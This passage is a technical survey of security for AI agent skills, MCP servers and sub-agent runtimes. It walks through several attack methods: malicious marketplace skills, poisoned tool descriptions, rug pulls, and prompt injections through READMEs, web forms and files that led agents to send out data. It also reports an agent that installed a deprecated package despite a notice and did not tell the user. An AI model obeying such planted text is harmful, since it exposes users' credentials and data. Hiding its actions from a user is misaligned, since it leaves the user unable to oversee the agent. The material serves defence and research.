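*ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi, reports an audit of all 2,857 skills on the marketplace at the time. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. They identified 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign because those skills used nearly identical tactics. Koi doesn't say how it chose which skills to flag, so readers can't estimate how many malicious ones it missed.

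Most of the campaign's skills looked like ordinary tools. Koi lists 111 for cryptocurrency, 57 for YouTube, and 51 for finance and social media. Another 29 had names similar to the name of ClawHub's command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it. The documentation included instructions to install a "prerequisite" from another site, and the program users downloaded stole passwords and keys.

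The program that stole credentials was therefore outside the skill. A malware scanner that checked only the skill's folder could have found nothing, and the attackers could have replaced the program without changing the skill's digest.

Of the other six skills, two searched a prediction market as advertised, but a line hidden among hundreds of lines of working code gave the attackers control of the machine during an ordinary search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, including its credentials, to an outside address. The remaining three told users to install a fake authentication program.

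By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. The malicious share had fallen from about 12% to just under 8%, although the number had more than doubled. The security company Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages over the marketplace's history. VPNCentral reports that these came from only 12 accounts, one of which published 677. Limiting how much a new publisher could upload would have slowed the campaign considerably, even if no one had read the skills.

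Other surveys found very different rates of malicious skills. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, reports that Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a scan of 98,380 skills across several platforms that confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious. The surveys covered different marketplaces and probably required different levels of proof, so the ClawHub figures shouldn't be applied to skills in general.

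Bhardwaj treats this scan as support for another study, which found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills. But vulnerabilities are often accidental, so this figure is weak evidence of how many authors are hostile.

Koi responded by releasing Clawdex, a skill that checks other skills against a list of known malicious ones. The list is useful, but it includes only skills that somebody has already found. By mid-February, Koi was also finding malicious skills that posed as security scanners, so someone looking for protection could have installed one of them instead.

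Skills remained an effective way to distribute malware. Li and colleagues describe a July 2026 campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was stopped. The malware collected cloud credentials and keys from developers' computers and from automated build and test machines.

### Why skills are harder to confine than typed tools

A typed tool has a name and a fixed set of arguments. Suppose a child's only tool takes a city and returns the weather. Hostile text can make the child request the wrong city, but the child cannot use the tool to request a file.

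A skill has no such interface. Its text affects how the model uses all the tools the agent already has. If a child agent gets the weather from a skill and also has a file tool, one sentence in the skill can lead the model to read a private file. The program receives a valid call to a permitted tool and can't reliably detect that the user didn't want it.

A second difficulty is that the model can run a bundled script without reading its source. In the two prediction-market skills that Koi found, the hidden line ran during a normal search, so a model using one of them could have received ordinary search results with no sign that the line had run.

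Earlier systems were more restrictive than skills. Li and colleagues compare skills with ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024 and which had little in common with today's coding-agent plugins. Each ChatGPT plugin had a manifest listing its operations and their arguments. Its code ran on the provider's servers, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publication. Few developers or users adopted the system, partly because writing a manifest required knowing how to program, and OpenAI closed it in April 2024.

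The Model Context Protocol kept typed calls but let servers run on the user's machine and required no review. Skills then replaced the typed interface with plain language, so anyone who could write instructions could make one. That change also removed the list of operations that a program could have enforced.

Li and colleagues sort the resulting threats into seven categories, which they divide into 19 scenarios.

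| Stage of the attack | Category | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching users and gaining their trust | Supply chain compromise | Marketplaces that require no review |
| | Consent abuse | One approval that lasts indefinitely |
| Acting once the skill is active | Prompt injection | No boundary between instructions and data |
| | Code execution | Bundled scripts, and code they download while running |
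| | Data exfiltration | Credentials and private code within the agent's reach |
| Spreading further | Persistence | Memory and configuration that the agent can change |
| | Multi-agent propagation | Agents that pass work to one another |

For each scenario, they also record whether the skill standard causes the problem or leaves it to the agent program. This matters when choosing where to run a skill, because the same skill file runs in a sandbox through Anthropic's API but can run with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, which now has optional isolation. A developer can therefore reduce the danger from scripts without waiting for the standard to change.

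Li and colleagues conclude that incremental fixes alone can't solve the worst problems: the missing boundary between instructions and data, approval that persists, and capability declarations that no program has to enforce. That seems right for preventing hostile text from influencing a model. The conclusion is less discouraging if the aim is to limit the damage, since a skill can't make a child agent use a tool the agent doesn't have. But restricting tools this way requires knowing which ones a legitimate skill needs, which is difficult.

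### Declared capability sets

Bhardwaj proposes SkillFortify, in which each skill declares the access it needs and software checks the declaration. There are four access levels: NONE, READ, WRITE and ADMIN. A weather skill might declare READ for the network and NONE for files.

SkillFortify checks a skill through abstract interpretation, which analyses a program without running it on every possible input. The analysis produces an estimate, Â(s), that includes everything skill s can actually access, A(s), so A(s) ⊆ Â(s). If the estimate also falls within the access the skill declares, D(s), then A(s) ⊆ Â(s) ⊆ D(s), and the skill stays within its declaration on every run.

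The analysis can reject a harmless skill when its estimate is too large, but this is safer than accepting a harmful one. Bhardwaj limits the guarantee to the modelled domain, so it does not cover behaviour that the program model omits.

Under a second theorem, a running skill cannot gain authority beyond the transitive closure of its declared set, provided that code in its environment can use only the resources it has been given. The closure contains everything in the declaration and everything reachable through it, so declaring a helper that can write files adds writing files to the closure. If a skill declares the command line, the closure includes whatever the command line can reach, and the theorem then guarantees very little.

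Ordinary coding agents don't provide that environment, because a skill's script usually runs with the user's own privileges. Bhardwaj's design would enforce the limits at run time, but a user would need an agent program that implements it. A proof about a script also doesn't cover what a model does after reading the skill's instructions. To limit that, the program would have to apply the declaration to the agent itself, for example by starting a child agent with only the declared tools.

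Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 270 malicious and 270 benign skills. It raised no false alarms and achieved an F1 score of 96.15%, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of malicious skills detected. This implies that it caught 250 of the malicious skills and missed 20. The false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, because 270 benign skills are too few to rule that out. At that rate, SkillFortify would wrongly flag around 100 skills on a marketplace the size of ClawHub in February.

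More seriously, the test gives little support to the formal approach. Bhardwaj criticises existing scanners for relying on known patterns and quotes Cisco's warning about its own scanner that "no findings does not mean no risk". But according to the abstract, SkillFortify's information-flow analysis found no malicious skill that pattern matching alone had missed. Bhardwaj claims the opposite in the introduction, that combining the two reveals attacks invisible to pattern matching. The abstract is probably right, because its negative result is more specific and goes against the author's interest.

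The malicious skills in the test came from ClawHavoc and from MalTool, a collection that researchers built partly with a coding model. The results therefore don't show how well SkillFortify would detect a new kind of attack designed to evade it.

Even with perfect enforcement, a skill could declare that it reads files and connects to the network, then send the user's keys to its author without exceeding its declaration. Someone still has to decide whether a weather skill has any reason to read files. A declaration makes that question short enough for a person to answer before a child agent starts.

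### What a matching digest proves

If the digest of an installed skill matches the digest of the reviewed version, the files are, for practical purposes, identical. This rules out a later change by the author, a hijacker or the marketplace. It doesn't show that the files are safe, because a skill that was already malicious when reviewed would also match.

A digest also covers only the files it was computed from. It doesn't cover a program that the user downloads by following the instructions, code that a script fetches while running, or responses from a remote service. Pinned packages for MCP servers have the same limit.

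Even if a skill's text stays the same, what an agent does with it can change. A reviewer may have approved the skill for an agent that could only read files, and the same text can have worse consequences in a child agent with a command line. The approval should therefore record which tools the reviewer assumed the agent would have. Bhardwaj's proposed lock file, which lists the exact versions to install, partly does this by storing each entry's capability analysis result.

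Pinning also blocks security fixes. Background updates deliver those fixes but can deliver an attacker's code too, as Plugin4Shell showed. A reasonable compromise is to download the new version without activating it and keep using the old one until somebody has reviewed the changes. If the old version has a known flaw, the user can switch the skill off in the meantime.

Checking the digest during installation doesn't detect later edits, and agents such as Hermes can write to their own skill folders. The program should therefore compute and check the digest again when the child starts, and load the skill from a copy that neither the parent nor the child can change.

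## MCP servers and connectors

An agent program can pin a skill to a fixed version by checking a digest of its files. An MCP server is harder to pin because it is a running program, often on somebody else's computer, and can send different text with every reply.

The protocol leaves protection against this to the agent program. Model Context Protocol requires the program to get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this requirement. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), only recommends that a person be able to refuse each call.

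### From configuration to returned data

When a child agent gets a weather forecast from an MCP server, instructions, code and credentials can enter at different steps.

| Step | What happens | What can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Someone adds an entry containing a command to run (local server) or a web address (remote server) | Code, through the command; credentials, in the entry or in environment variables |
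| Start | The agent program runs the command or contacts the address | Code: a local server and every package it depends on |
| Listing | The server returns each tool's name, description and argument schema, and the program adds them to the model's context | Instructions, in any of that text |
| Call | The model proposes a call and the program sends the arguments to the server | Credentials: the server acts with its own keys or the user's token. Private data can also leave in the arguments |
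| Result | The server returns text, images or links, or asks the user for more information | Instructions, in anything the model reads |

When the program asks a server which features it supports, the server can also send general instructions (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). A user who reviews only the tool descriptions will miss these instructions.

Under the July 2026 MCP specification, a server can offer different tools to callers with different credentials, but it can't vary the list between connections that use the same credentials. Giving a child agent a token with fewer rights can therefore shorten its tool list, but giving it a separate connection with the same credentials can't.

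Many servers aren't set up for such tokens. The security company Astrix analyzed 5,200 open-source servers and found that 88% needed credentials, but only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing limited tokens that the user can revoke (cited in Doerrfeld, 2026, *7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities*). Of the servers analyzed, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, which usually carry the same rights whichever agent uses them.

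### Local and remote servers

A local server runs under the user's account, so it can usually read her files and use her saved logins as soon as it starts. However, she can pin its code.

A remote server normally has no such access to her machine, but its operator can change it after she has approved it. A connector mainly endangers her account at the outside service. Anthropic keeps reviewing the servers in its own connector directory and advises users to test any others on fake data first. A test can reveal that a server is already malicious, but it can't rule out harmful changes later.

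Connecting to a remote server can also involve running local code. SD Times' *JFrog finds MCP-related vulnerability, highlighting need for stronger focus on security* describes a flaw in mcp-remote, which lets agent programs that support only local servers connect to remote ones. The flaw could let an untrusted remote server run commands on the user's machine. The maintainer fixed it in version 0.1.16.

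### The dispute over local server commands

Starting a local server means running a command. In April 2026, the security company OX Security and Anthropic disagreed publicly about who is responsible for ensuring the command is safe. Anthropic's official MCP software kits, which developers use to build agent programs, accept a command and its arguments and run them. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but the command has already run.

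OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a design flaw in the kits for every supported programming language. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms. They also listed ten vulnerabilities in products built on the kits, including Agent Zero, and marked only three as patched.

Anthropic told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because an attack needs "explicit user permission for the file change". According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic later revised its security policy to advise caution with local server connections, but still held developers responsible for securing their code.

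Anthropic's claim holds only if the person giving permission is the one whose machine will run the command, and she sees what she is permitting. Both conditions are met when a developer writes an entry in her own configuration file. They weren't met in LangFlow, a tool with a web interface, where OX Security found that strangers could submit a server command without logging in. OX counted more than 915 LangFlow installations reachable from the internet.

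The code editor Windsurf didn't meet the second condition. Its agent could change the server configuration without showing the user the change. OX calls this attack "zero-click", although its own account begins with the user copying a prompt from the attacker's website. OX says exploiting the other code editors and coding agents it names, including Claude Code and Cursor, required some user interaction. One-click installers can also undermine Anthropic's argument. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, a proposal to change the protocol, warns that they can run commands without the user's review or consent.

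OX's claim depends on whether the kit could distinguish a developer's command from a stranger's, since it receives both as ordinary text. OX suggested that developers either fix a list of permitted commands in advance or set a flag that explicitly allows any command. OX says its proposed repairs would have "instantly protected" millions of users. The flag would be a useful warning, but it would not have done that, because developers could still set it.

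A list of permitted commands also has to cover their arguments. Flowise, another tool that OX tested, allowed only certain commands, but the researchers got around this by using an argument to one of them.

So many products make the same mistake that the kit probably makes it too easy, and a safer default would have helped, even though Anthropic is right that software for launching a chosen program has to launch it. The US National Security Agency issued guidance on MCP in May 2026. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the agency attributes much of the risk to implementation, including weak access controls and poor approval workflows. This is closer to Anthropic's view of where the fault lies, but it doesn't excuse unsafe defaults.

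When a parent agent delegates to a child, neither should be able to edit the server configuration, because a new entry is a command that the program will run later. The planted file in the Downloads folder showed this.

### Pinned servers that still changed

A user who chooses a safe command may still get different code each time it runs. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports tests by the security company Corelight on an administrator's workstation in its lab. The configuration named one fixed release of an MCP server and didn't change, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including its cryptography library.

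The cause was the launcher, uvx, which downloads and runs Python packages. The developers of one community server had supplied a lock file with a digest for every dependency, but uvx did not use it. Although the user had pinned the server, uvx selected versions of its roughly 60 dependencies afresh from the public index whenever it rebuilt the server's environment.

The coding assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a stored copy, but the store held 19 builds of the same release. An attacker's version of a package may be available for only minutes or hours, so rebuilding this often makes a user more likely to install it.

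Zorz doesn't report that any of the changed packages was malicious, but a malicious dependency would have had the same access as the servers on that workstation, which connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall. The danger is realistic, since Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes an attack on widely used JavaScript packages, some of which the official MCP kit for TypeScript depends on indirectly.

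Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry. Some of these servers fetch packages only during installation or when someone builds an image, so not all 23 can necessarily change at every start.

The repair worked in a small trial. Corelight pinned five servers to a commit, installed each once from a lock file with digests, launched them directly and switched off update checks. Over two weeks, the servers started 457 times, and the installed packages always matched the original list. Like pinning a plugin, freezing a server means missing updates. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day.

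If a child agent's definition starts its own server through such a launcher, the child may therefore run different code from an identical child started a few days earlier. To keep this code from changing, the user has to install the server beforehand and point the definition to that installation.

### Servers that nobody maintains

Sometimes the agent chooses which MCP server to install. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes a Glow Labs study of transcripts from real coding sessions. When developers asked for a server by purpose, such as one for GitHub, agents sometimes installed an abandoned package even though GitHub maintains its own server.

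In 98% of the sessions, the agent appears to have taken the package name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake. Help Net Security gives no sample size.

The explanation is plausible. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes the same problem with other developer tools, where years of tutorials for an old tool outweigh a few months of material about its replacement.

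Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the abandoned servers. The worst was in a server for controlling a web browser, where a prompt injection could lead the agent to start any program on the machine. The user had approved only web browsing, but the agent program treated the call as covered by that approval. The maintainers replied that they had archived the project in May 2025 and would not fix it.

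The deprecated packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025, according to Glow Labs. One user can account for many downloads, especially if a launcher or automated build fetches the package repeatedly, so this is not a count of affected people. Glow Labs had seen no attacks using the flaws.

Telling the agent to check a package first isn't enough. In one session, the agent looked up a package, received a notice that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. The program could instead refuse any server that isn't on an approved list, which would also keep a parent agent from choosing an abandoned server for its child.

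### Poisoned descriptions and unaudited data

A well-maintained server can still send hostile text. In tool poisoning, that text is in a tool's description. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) tested a clock server from a public collection of malicious servers. Its tool description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server. The attack didn't require the model to call the clock tool, because the description was already in the model's context.

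Leaving unused tools out of a child agent therefore removes their descriptions as well as the abilities they provide. A child that only needs to make a payment doesn't need to read a clock tool's description.

A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it. Bühler and colleagues call this a rug pull and give the example of a weather tool that adds hostile instructions after its third call. The attack works when nothing compares the current definition with the approved one. An agent program could store a digest of each tool's approved name, description and schema, then block the tool if any of them change. Some servers let their operators keep the text from changing. Lawrence (2026), in *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10*, says that operators can pin descriptions in the configuration, although the pinned text will still influence agents.

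Servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but a hostile server can label its tools falsely. The protocol treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, though Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that many servers omit the labels and that agent programs differ in how strictly they apply this default. Even an accurate read-only label only means that the tool doesn't change anything, and the text it returns may still be unsafe.

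Auditing a connector does not cover the data it returns. In Anthropic's example, an audited GitHub connector loads a poisoned README file. The connector correctly fetches the README from the project the user named, but the project's author wrote that file, possibly after the audit, and the auditor never saw it.

The same thing can happen inside a company's own systems. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes ForcedLeak, in which an attacker submitted instructions through a public web form that created a record in the company's customer database. When an employee asked an agent to process the record, the agent followed the instructions and sent out sensitive data. The agent had treated the database as trusted, although anyone could add text to it.

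Anthropic recommends inspecting tool results before the model reads them, because afterwards the log shows only a successful, authorised call. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls go through proxies that can inspect the results with a small, fast model. Anthropic concedes that this inspection is imperfect. Limiting the tools an agent can use after reading the text is more dependable. A child agent can, for example, read README files without being able to send anything out.

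### AgentBound's permission manifests

AgentBound restricts the server itself. Bühler and colleagues modelled it on Android's app permissions. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that describes the server's purpose and lists which of 18 capabilities it needs, such as reading files, making outgoing network connections and using the camera.

The manifest names only general kinds of access, which the user turns into specific permissions when the server runs. In the researchers' example, an agent documents a code project with two servers:

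1. The file server's manifest declares reading and writing, and the web server's manifest declares outgoing network access.
2. The user approves reading from the project folder, writing to one README file and connecting to one documentation site.
3. AgentBound starts each server in its own container, an isolated environment that initially has no access to the user's files or network.
4. It adds the approved folder, file and site, and blocks everything else.

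If the agent requests a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the run. The manifest sets an upper limit on permissions, and the user's choices narrow it. The server needs no changes. Permissions that vary between runs, such as access to a particular folder, need approval each time, so users may start approving them out of habit.

The researchers had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers to see whether this could be done with little effort. The generated manifests listed outgoing network access as necessary for 83.1% of the servers, reading environment variables for 79.6% and reading files for 74.1%. A manifest that doesn't narrow these permissions will therefore often allow a server both to read private data and to send it out. Most of the protection comes from limiting access to specific folders, variables and sites.

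The paper reports 80.9% accuracy, based on a survey of the servers' developers. The researchers sent manifests to 96 projects, and about three-quarters didn't reply. Their percentages imply that developers accepted 17 manifests, rejected four and were still discussing another four, so the 80.9% is 17 of the 21 settled cases.

A closer check on 48 servers compared the generated manifests with ones that two of the authors wrote by hand. They agreed on 787 of 816 capability decisions, or 96.4%. This rate is inflated because most servers obviously don't need a camera or Bluetooth, and each such case counts as an agreement. Only 28 of the 48 generated manifests matched the handwritten ones completely.

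The researchers reported that most of the differences were omissions. Omitting a needed capability is a safer error than including an unnecessary one, because it makes the server fail instead of giving it extra authority.

In the security tests, AgentBound stopped a server the researchers had written to steal a login key. They also tested it on 14 malicious servers from two public collections. By the researchers' descriptions, AgentBound stopped eight, didn't stop five and blocked some of the last one's attacks. The researchers wrote the manifests for ten of these servers by hand, so the results show how well AgentBound works with carefully chosen permissions. AgentBound added less than half a second to server startup and less than a millisecond to each operation.

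The failures show that a manifest cannot stop attacks that use permitted access. The clock server broke no rule, because its description changed how the model used another server's permitted tool. AgentBound also didn't stop an attack through a database server's legitimate access to its database. AgentBound limits what a server's process can reach, but it doesn't check whether the user wanted a permitted action.

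Permission to contact a site can also allow more than the user expects. Anthropic found this in Cowork, whose network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's own service. A malicious file gave the agent an attacker's key for that service, and the agent used it to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this by having a proxy reject any key other than the session's own. A manifest that lists only addresses would have the same weakness as the filter alone.

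AgentBound installs the server's package from its public registry before it closes the network, so a malicious dependency's installation script could run while the network is still open. If the approved files and keys are already in the container by then, the script could send them out. Installing the server beforehand from a lock file, as Corelight did, would prevent this. AgentBound can't confine a remote server, because that server runs on its operator's computers.

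### Local servers outside Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic once isolated local servers in Cowork and then gave that up. Cowork originally ran the whole agent in a virtual machine that could see only the folders the user had shared, and local MCP servers ran there too. Anthropic later moved the servers onto the user's ordinary system, for three reasons:

- they were harder to audit inside the virtual machine
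- updates to the virtual machine could break their dependencies
- some needed to work with other programs on the computer, such as databases, and had to run outside anyway

Anthropic now treats local servers like any other software a user might install, and administrators decide which ones to allow. This change did not affect remote servers.

Anthropic also moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine, because Cowork had become unusable when the machine failed to start. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, since the code the agent runs is still confined. That reasoning doesn't apply to local MCP servers, which run outside the virtual machine. An agent in Cowork can't use its own commands to open a private file elsewhere on the computer, but it may be able to open the file through a local server.

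The decision is understandable for a product whose users are mostly not programmers, because a server that often breaks is no use to them. But it means administrators can't rely on the virtual machine to contain a local server. They have to either approve each local server as they would any program with full access to the user's account, or leave local servers switched off.

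## Four runtimes that limit what a child starts with

Most coding agents give a child nearly everything its parent has and leave the user to take things away. Four other runtimes have built-in limits on what a child starts with. One is eve, which the web hosting company Vercel develops for people who build their own agents. The other three, OpenParallax, Metis and Agent libOS, are research systems, each described and tested in a single-author paper.

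To compare the four runtimes, suppose a parent agent can read and edit a project, run commands and deploy the software. It starts a child to draft release notes. The child needs to read the project's files and history but has no reason to deploy anything.

### A child with its own directory

An eve agent is a directory of files, as Vercel's *Introducing eve* explains, and a specialist child is a directory inside it. Sabic (2026), in *How to use subagents with eve*, calls this a declared subagent. It starts as follows:

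1. The developer creates a directory for the release-notes child, with a description of when to use it and a tool for reading the project's history.
2. When she builds the project, eve finds the directory and registers the child as a tool. The build fails if the description is missing or the name clashes with another tool.
3. The parent's model calls that tool with a task message.
4. eve opens a new session with the child's own instructions and tools.
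5. The child's model reads the message and makes its first tool call.

The child inherits none of the instructions, tools, connections, skills or hooks of the root, the agent at the top of the project. Where the child's directory leaves something out, eve supplies the framework's default. According to Vercel, every eve agent has a sandbox, and default tools let the model run shell commands and edit files there. A child whose directory contains only a description should therefore still be able to run shell commands. Vercel also warns that the default sandbox does not replace network and credential controls, so developers have to add those themselves.

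Vercel's *Security model* describes the sandbox, where the command line runs, as having no secrets and no path back into the application. Tools that the developer writes run in the application and can use its keys. In Vercel's example, a tool for charging a card reads the payment key, and the model never sees it. A misled model can't reveal the key, but it can still use the tool to charge the card. The tools of different children presumably run in the same application, so giving each child its own directory doesn't give it its own credentials.

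eve can also start a child that copies its parent. The root has a built-in tool called `agent`, which starts a copy with the root's instructions, connections, skills, hooks and sandbox, and all its tools except those reserved for the root. Only the conversation and saved state start fresh. In the example, this copy could deploy the software. The developer may have written a narrow release-notes child, but the root's model can delegate to a copy instead, just as a parent in Claude Code can start a fork.

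According to Vercel's June documentation, every agent had the `agent` tool, so a declared child could start copies of itself. By November, Vercel had limited the tool to the root's session. In the June version, a developer could also replace the built-in tool with her own tool of the same name. If that still works, it would prevent copies altogether.

eve fixes a declared child's contents when the developer builds the project. Because the shell has no path back into the application, an agent can't use it to rewrite a child's directory, as a parent in Claude Code sometimes can. The conversation is less fixed. The parent can send a new message to an earlier child, which continues with everything it has already read.

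These are documented design features, not test results. Sabic explains how to confirm that a delegation ran but doesn't report trying to break the boundary. He also tells developers to require approval for sensitive tools wherever an agent can call them, rather than rely on delegation as an approval boundary.

### A tool list the child cannot extend

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, assumes that an attacker may already control the agent. OpenParallax, his personal agent for a user's own computer, therefore runs the agent and its tools in separate processes. The agent process communicates with the model but cannot open files or run commands. It must send each proposed call to an engine process, which checks the call and carries it out.

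When the parent starts the release-notes child, it names the child's tool groups, such as the file tools. The engine turns the group names into tool definitions. The child runs in its own sandboxed process and receives those definitions and a task description. The main agent can add groups as it works, using the `load_tools` tool, but the child doesn't have that tool. The child also can't start children of its own, read the parent's conversation or contact other children directly.

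When the child asks to read a file, the engine first applies rules, compiled into the program, that protect its own settings. It then passes the call to Shield, a checking system with up to four stages:

- a written policy
- pattern matching, alongside a small classifier trained to detect injected text
- a separate language model that sees only the proposed action
- the user

The parent decides how narrow the child's list is, so a parent under an attacker's influence could name every group. The capability registry proposed for OpenClaw has a role map that could override that choice, but OpenParallax has nothing like it.

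Fokou argues that a child cannot go beyond its groups because it has no tool for loading others. This stops a model that asks for more tools in the ordinary way. But if an attacker controls the child's process, as Fokou assumes, the process could send the engine a call to a tool the child was never shown. Fokou doesn't describe a check that compares each call with the child's groups. Without one, Shield's general rules would have to catch the call.

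Fokou tested Shield by bypassing the model and sending 280 harmful tool calls directly to the checks. He did this because the three models he first tried refused every attack, with or without Shield.

| Configuration | Harmful calls blocked | Legitimate calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 (36%) |

These figures probably overstate how well Shield would handle new attacks. Early testing exposed gaps in the policy, and Fokou added rules and 17 patterns to close them before he recorded the final results. The test included only 50 legitimate calls, so the default configuration's false alarm rate could be as high as about 6%.

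Of the 280 calls, 25 represented attacks involving several agents, and Shield blocked all of them. But the test sent calls to Shield without running the models, so the claims that a child stays within its groups and that its memory is separate are still based only on the design.

All agents share the engine and one instance of Shield, so they presumably also share its daily allowance of checks by the separate language model, which is 100 by default. That model stopped 73 of the 280 blocked attacks in Fokou's breakdown, although he describes the system as safe without those checks. A child that used up the allowance might therefore weaken protection for the other agents. Shield also examines the command that runs a script but not the script's contents.

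### A filtered list and a copied gate

In Yu (2026), *Metis*, the child's tools follow from a formula:

T_child = (T_p ∩ T_r ∩ T_c) \ D_r

Here T_p is the set of tools the parent can see, T_r lists the tools the child's profile allows, T_c lists the tools the delegation call allows, and D_r lists the tools the profile forbids. If T_r or T_c is missing, it removes nothing.

Suppose the parent has Read, Grep, Edit, Bash and Deploy. The release-notes profile allows Read, Grep, Bash and Fetch but also forbids Bash, and the delegation call gives no list. The child starts with Read and Grep. It doesn't get Fetch because the parent lacks it, and it doesn't get Bash because the profile forbids it. The formula guarantees that a child never gets a tool its parent lacks, but if the profile had no lists either, the child would get all five of the parent's tools, including Deploy.

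Metis also gives the child a copy of the parent's permission gate, the code that allows a call, refuses it or asks the user. The copy keeps the parent's rules and path limits but starts a new record of decisions. When the child calls Read, Metis finds the tool in the filtered list, and the gate first applies the restrictions of plan mode and the protection of sensitive paths and secrets, then the user's rules, the folder limits and the session's default. If the model proposes several calls at once, Metis gets the user's answers to all permission questions before it runs any of the calls.

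Metis copies the gate to the child, so a parent can't avoid the gate's rules by delegating, as it could if the child started without the session's hooks.

Metis can start a child either without the parent's history or as a fork with a snapshot of it. Yu gives one formula for both, so a fork can apparently have fewer tools than its parent, which Claude Code doesn't allow. The fork still has any hostile text that was in the snapshot.

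According to Yu, narrowing a child's authority doesn't isolate its process. The child runs on the same host and may share the parent's model provider, network, budget and stored tool output. An optional worktree separates only the child's changes to the repository.

Yu tested the child's limits with and without two protections, the gate and the filtered list. With both in place, Metis blocked an unauthorised action and hid all five tools that the child could have used to escape its limits. With both removed, the action went through and all five tools were visible. Yu ran only one case in each condition and removed the protections together, so the test shows that the pair works in that case, but not whether the gate alone would stop a call to a hidden tool.

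In a separate test, Yu gave the gate ten hand-written requests, two for each of five routes, including Bash and MCP. The gate decided all ten correctly. Yu checked only the decisions and didn't run the actions. Yu hasn't made the full evidence public, so other researchers can't yet check it.

### Seeing a tool without permission to use it

Hiding a tool and forbidding its use are different protections, as Jin and colleagues' distinction between registration and authorization suggests. In *Agent libOS*, Zhang (2026) builds a runtime around this difference. The runtime is for agents that gain abilities while they run, for example by loading a skill, writing a tool or connecting to a server.

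Zhang writes A_p for the actions that agent p can see and C_p for its authority over things that already exist, such as files and servers. The main rule is that an increase in the first does not imply an increase in the second:

Δ⁺A_p ⇏ Δ⁺C_p

Suppose the parent starts the release-notes child and delegates permission to read the project folder. Delegation can keep or narrow the parent's permission but never widen it. The child has its own tool table, memory area and message queue. It loads a skill for writing release notes, which adds instructions and makes a shell tool visible. The child's model then generates a request to read the list of changes.

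The runtime admits a request r only if every part of this condition holds:

OpAdmit(p, r) = live(p) ∧ cap(C_p, r) ∧ ceiling(M_p, r) ∧ policyOrHuman(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ primitive(r)

The process must still be running and have permission for that operation on that file. The request must fall within any limit set for the task (M_p), and a policy or a person must approve it. The request must also fit the budget and go through one of the runtime's own low-level operations, where the checks take place. The child's request to read the file meets all these conditions.

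If the child next tries to use the shell, the runtime refuses the call because the child has no permission to run commands, even though the tool is visible to its model. A person's approval can't override the missing permission, which gives some protection against a tired user carelessly approving the call.

The task limit fully restricts an agent only if the operator writes it explicitly. Otherwise, the runtime creates a record that limits the agent's own requests for permission but doesn't prevent the operator from granting more later.

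Agent libOS checks the movement of data separately. It labels data by sensitivity, and the labels stay attached when one agent passes data to another, so a parent can't remove a label by sending the data through a child. The checks cover only data that passes through the runtime, so they don't stop a trusted service from forwarding what it receives.

The agents still share a host and an ordinary Python process, and Zhang doesn't claim the runtime is a kernel sandbox. An approved shell command or local MCP server can use the host account's authority outside the runtime's checks, which is the same weakness local servers have elsewhere.

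Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks with known permitted and forbidden effects. The full runtime completed them all without wrongful refusals, and none of its 119 effects was unauthorised. Zhang then removed individual protections. Without the rule that narrows a child's authority, one of 120 effects was unauthorised. This is direct evidence that the rule matters, but from a single case. Removing approval at the point of use caused no unauthorised effects, so these tasks can't show what that protection adds to safety.

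Another experiment tested hiding tools while keeping permissions the same. In 15 pairs of runs with a real model, one version revealed tools through skills as needed and the other showed the full list from the start. Both versions achieved the intended result in every run. Revealing tools gradually cut the average prompt total from 104,238 to 71,246 tokens but raised the average number of model calls from 3.7 to 6.6.

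Hiding a tool keeps any poisoned text in its description out of the model's context. But the runtime also needs to check permission when the agent calls a tool, because a skill or a compromised process may make the hidden tool available again.

### Starting empty compared with filtering

The difference between starting empty and filtering is clearest when the parent changes. Suppose the developer adds a second deployment tool to the parent a month after defining the release-notes child.

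In eve, a declared child doesn't get a new tool unless someone puts it in the child's directory. In Metis, the child gets the new tool unless a list of allowed tools excludes it. In OpenParallax, later children get the tool if the developer adds it to a group that the parent already gives them. In Agent libOS, a child may be able to see the tool but can't use it without permission for that operation.

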